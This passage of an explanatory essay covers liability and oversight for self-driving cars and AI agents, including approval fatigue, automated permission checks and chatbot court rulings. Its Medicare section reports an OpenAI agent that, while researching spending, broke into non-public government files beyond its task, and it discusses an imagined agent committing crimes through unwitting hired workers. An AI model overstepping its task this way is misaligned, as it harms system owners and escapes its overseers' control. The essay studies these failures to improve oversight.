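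She must also be ready to take over. If the car reaches the end of the motorway, it issues a "transition demand", which must be noticeable and give her enough time to respond. Her immunity ends when that time runs out. If she has fallen asleep, the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond, for example by stopping, but she may face prosecution for what happens next.

If the car itself drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or compensate people, or suspend the authorisation. It is a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information from it, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable too. Anyone the car injures can claim from its insurer under an earlier Act of 2018, without having to prove that a person drove carelessly. The insurer can then try to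 recover the money from the manufacturer.

The scheme removes the first of Bainbridge's two tasks, since Maya no longer has a legal duty to watch the road. It keeps the second but makes it easier by providing a warning and a fallback. The scheme would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because their cars needed constant supervision. The Act deals with such cars mainly by making it an offence to market them in a way likely to confuse people about whether they can drive themselves unmonitored. A name like Autopilot would be an obvious test of that offence.

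Most of this is not yet in force. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Ministers brought forward the permits for pilot driverless taxi and bus services to a target date of spring 2026.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or separately. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Cars already on the market when the new rules take effect stay under the old ones, so the new directive will not cover most cars on European roads for years.

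A claimant has to show only that a defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and whether it keeps learning after sale. According to the preamble, foreseeable use can include misuse through lack of concentration, which would weaken a defence like Tesla's. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that arise later from their updates or from their failure to supply a safety update.

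It is difficult to prove that driving software is defective without seeing its logs. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant shows that her case is plausible. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes the product defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is at least likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. A disclosure order like this would have made it easier for the sub-postmasters to obtain Fujitsu's error log, for which they needed a large joint lawsuit.

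The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a refused loan or a discriminatory hiring decision. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people who sue over someone's fault in developing or using AI. It would have given them access to evidence and, in some cases, a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's own law still governs those claims.

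### Fault, defect or a rule set in advance

The European rules would divide the same loss differently from the American cases. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a European court found Autopilot defective on the Key Largo facts and valued the losses as the jury did, Tesla would owe the victims the whole $129 million, whether or not McGee could pay his share, and could then seek that share from him. Tesla would still owe less than it does now, because the directive does not provide for punitive damages. The $129 million would probably be lower too, because European courts usually award much less for injuries than American juries do.

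Fault-based liability gives people who can prevent a crash more reason to do so. If Vasquez had faced no consequences, the next safety driver would have had less reason to put her phone away. But prosecutors look first at the person in the seat, whose failure is on video, while Uber's decision to remove the second employee was spread across meetings and budgets. Product liability can cover such decisions, but it is slow. Benavides's family is still in court more than seven years after her death. A large award may also discourage companies from adding safety features, as the Chamber warns, although the verdict gives them an equally good reason to add a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

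Britain's approach compensates victims faster and makes liability clearer for the person in the seat, provided that the regulator authorises only cars that can drive themselves. Its weak point is the boundary between self-driving and assisted driving. Since 2023, Ford has been allowed to offer a system in Britain that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways, as long as they keep watching the road. For most of the journey, the driver's only task is monitoring, which Bainbridge considered people unsuited to, and the law still treats them as the driver if they miss a hazard.

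## AI agents that act faster than people can approve

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to follow hundreds of actions, each taking a second or two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. A chatbot can explain how to get a refund, while an agent with access to the payment system can issue one.

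Suppose Amir owns a few small hotels and asks an agent to clear a backlog of complaints. The agent reads an email, looks up the booking, takes a step such as paying a refund, and uses the result to choose the next step. Clearing the backlog takes 500 actions. Most are lookups, but some pay out money or change a guest's records. Like the staff of the invented town's parking office, Amir can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the log afterwards. He can also set permissions before the agent starts, such as allowing refunds of up to €50 and blocking access to payroll.

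### What approval costs and what it catches

If Amir needs 20 seconds to check an action and the agent needs two seconds to perform it, the times are:

```
agent working alone         500 x  2 s =  1,000 s = about 17 minutes
Amir approves everything    500 x 20 s = 10,000 s = about 2.8 hours
Amir checks 5% of the log    25 x 20 s =    500 s = about 8 minutes
```

If one of the 500 actions cancels the booking of a guest who arrives tomorrow, a random 5 per cent sample of the log has only a 5 per cent chance of including it. If the agent made ten such mistakes, the sample would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. Random checks are a reasonable way to discover a repeated fault but a poor way to find a single serious one. Amir would do better to read every entry for an action that moved money or deleted something.

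Requiring a person to approve every action is slow, and its safety depends on that person reading the four-hundredth request as carefully as the first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 13.6 per cent refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At that later rate, a person approving every action caught about as much as someone carefully reading a random 5 per cent of the log, although a refusal stops the command before it does damage.

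An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing human approval with this check as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic designed the test and sells the product. The testers may also have been less careful because they were working on a mock project, where mistakes had no consequences for them. In real use people approve 97 per cent of requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

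### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The February study looked at how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

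Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. People who approve each step rarely need to interrupt the agent, because they can refuse a step instead, while those who let it run have to step in when it goes wrong. Fewer approvals therefore do not necessarily mean less supervision.

The study gives weaker evidence that these interruptions prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Others had already got the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were steering the work, and they could do that attentively and still miss a dangerous command. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

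Claude Code sometimes stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These pauses are useful, but they make supervision depend partly on the software being supervised, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments. In data from the company's other customers, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex ones.

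Anthropic was studying its own product and used Claude to classify much of the data. It could not see agents built on other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Amir has no such test for whether a guest deserved a refund. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that governments should not require a person to approve every action. Its later experiment supports that conclusion, since the testers' approvals stopped so little, but the result would carry more weight if someone outside the industry repeated the experiment.

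### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent run by OpenAI opened non-public files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

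OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The model was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent did obtain aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

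People took far longer to respond than the agent had taken to act. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
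| 11 September | Services Australia's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office heard about it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old test and training runs, after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. It waited about four weeks before writing to Services Australia, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public that staff checked once a day.

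Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but conceded it should have told those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended.

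Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when it has only partial information. It also monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let the company alert New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

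OpenAI was both developer and user. It built the model, chose to run it without the usual safeguards, set the task and kept the record of what the agent did. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, deciding and intervening. OpenAI's loop failed at sensing, because for up to 54 days nobody there knew there was anything to decide. Approving each action would also have been impractical, because the company's later review covered billions of runs. But Albanese said the website had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and software can detect a refusal. OpenAI could have set a rule in advance to pause any run after repeated refusals until a person had looked at it.

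Services Australia had no control over what the agent did. It was responsible for securing an ageing website and noticing intruders, and it failed to do either. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the data to be moved to a newer government platform.

Legislators had not required companies to report such incidents, so OpenAI decided when to write. The government has since set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. By October it was considering whether to make reporting mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and whether the breach had broken Australian law. A duty to report would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but it would not have helped during the first 54 days without a duty to monitor. The government would still have needed to make sure the right people read the report.

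### Liability for what the software writes or does

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated a company that disowned its chatbot's output. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

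Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In a passage that the legal scholar Kelvin Low (2024) singles out, the tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It called the argument remarkable, since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) presents the decision as a small step from earlier law, which dealt with the output of pre-programmed tools. It is also a modest precedent, which the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) described as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis.

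The German case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. Two related publishers complained that searches for their name with the German word for "scam" produced an overview saying that they were a scam and lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. They said the AI had confused them with unrelated companies. Their lawyers wrote to Google in February 2026. Google told them to use an online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information.

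On 28 May the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the AI Overviews as Google's own content, so Google cannot use the protections that EU law gives to search engines and to hosts of other people's material. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google had also argued that users should check the results for themselves. The court was right to reject this argument, because the publisher suffers whenever a reader does not check. The interim order restrains future statements and awards no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

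In both cases, the company ran the software on its own site and the harm came from false statements. If Amir's agent promises a guest a refund, *Moffatt* suggests that his hotel is liable to her for it. The ruling does not settle whether Amir could then recover the money from the agent's developer. Product liability law could hold a developer liable if a defective agent injured somebody, but a cancelled booking is a different kind of loss.

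Criminal law is harder to apply, because most serious offences require intent or something close to it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. It might even hire people through online job platforms who have no idea what they are contributing to. The user did not intend the crime, the hired workers did not know about it, and software cannot have a guilty mind. Krook sees a responsibility gap here and proposes several ways to close it:

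| Who | Proposed basis of liability |
|---|---|
| Users | Intent, if they knowingly get round an agent's safeguards; recklessness; strict liability for risks that are common knowledge |
| People the agent hires | Much the same, with strict liability for commonly known risks |
| Developers | Duties of corporate governance, and strict liability for public harm and systemic risks |

Under strict liability, a court can convict without proof of fault. Krook also considers punishing the agent itself but rejects the idea as impractical.

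Strict liability would give Amir a reason to limit what his agent can do. But he cannot inspect the model, and every incident in the news changes what counts as common knowledge. The rule looks harshest for a courier paid by an agent to deliver a parcel, since the courier knows less than anyone else involved. It is more appropriate for developers, particularly a company in OpenAI's position in June, which controlled the model, the task and the safeguards.

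### Approving what matters or answering for the permissions

One response to the speed of agents is to require human approval only for consequential actions. If only 12 of the agent's 500 actions are refunds above €50, Amir can spend two minutes checking each one against the guest's complaint and finish in 24 minutes. People also seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to approve single actions. Many of the users who rejected plans may have preferred another approach, but they had evidently read the plan.

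Small actions add up. An agent that wrongly pays 200 refunds of €49 has lost Amir €9,800 without any single refund reaching his threshold. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight of single actions cannot deal with this, because approving every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, and a harmful pattern may become visible only after the harm is done. The paper recommends that the person in charge set a "normative agenda" in advance, made up of rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. Amir might cap refunds at €1,000 a day and require the agent to stop there. After each run he would read the log and revise the agenda.

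Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's emails. A human secretary learns from colleagues and conversation which matters are confidential. The agent hasn't learned this way, so the researcher has to spell out what a secretary would pick up on the job.

Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets the agenda must answer to others for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions. This duty is moral and falls short of legal liability. They distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the hotel, these could be, respectively, Amir forgetting the daily cap, the settings not matching the rule he had in mind, the agent breaking the rule, and nobody reading the log. The first and last are Amir's failures, while the other two may be the developer's.

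Nobody can foresee everything when setting permissions, as the loading bay showed. People also tend to grant too much. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about system commands. Some were presumably tired of the requests. If so, having to approve actions constantly had led them to set worse permissions. Many others never change the settings. The developer has in effect set the agenda for them, and on Baum and colleagues' reasoning it should answer for the defaults.

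The two approaches are compatible, since a rule about which actions need approval is a permission set in advance. Baum and colleagues treat them as complements. The approaches differ on who should be held accountable when a person has approved something harmful. Faas and colleagues report that participants in the drone experiment could reject every action on offer but did so in under 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting them would not have saved the drone. The researchers warn that designers may leave overseers such "pseudo-choices" so that the human still appears to decide.

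If Amir both sets the permissions and approves the refunds, he answers for the result. In a larger hotel chain, a manager would set the permissions and a night clerk would review the requests. It makes sense to hold the clerk responsible for a dozen large refunds that she has time to examine. But if the manager's settings send her 400 requests a night, the manager should answer for a bad one she misses.
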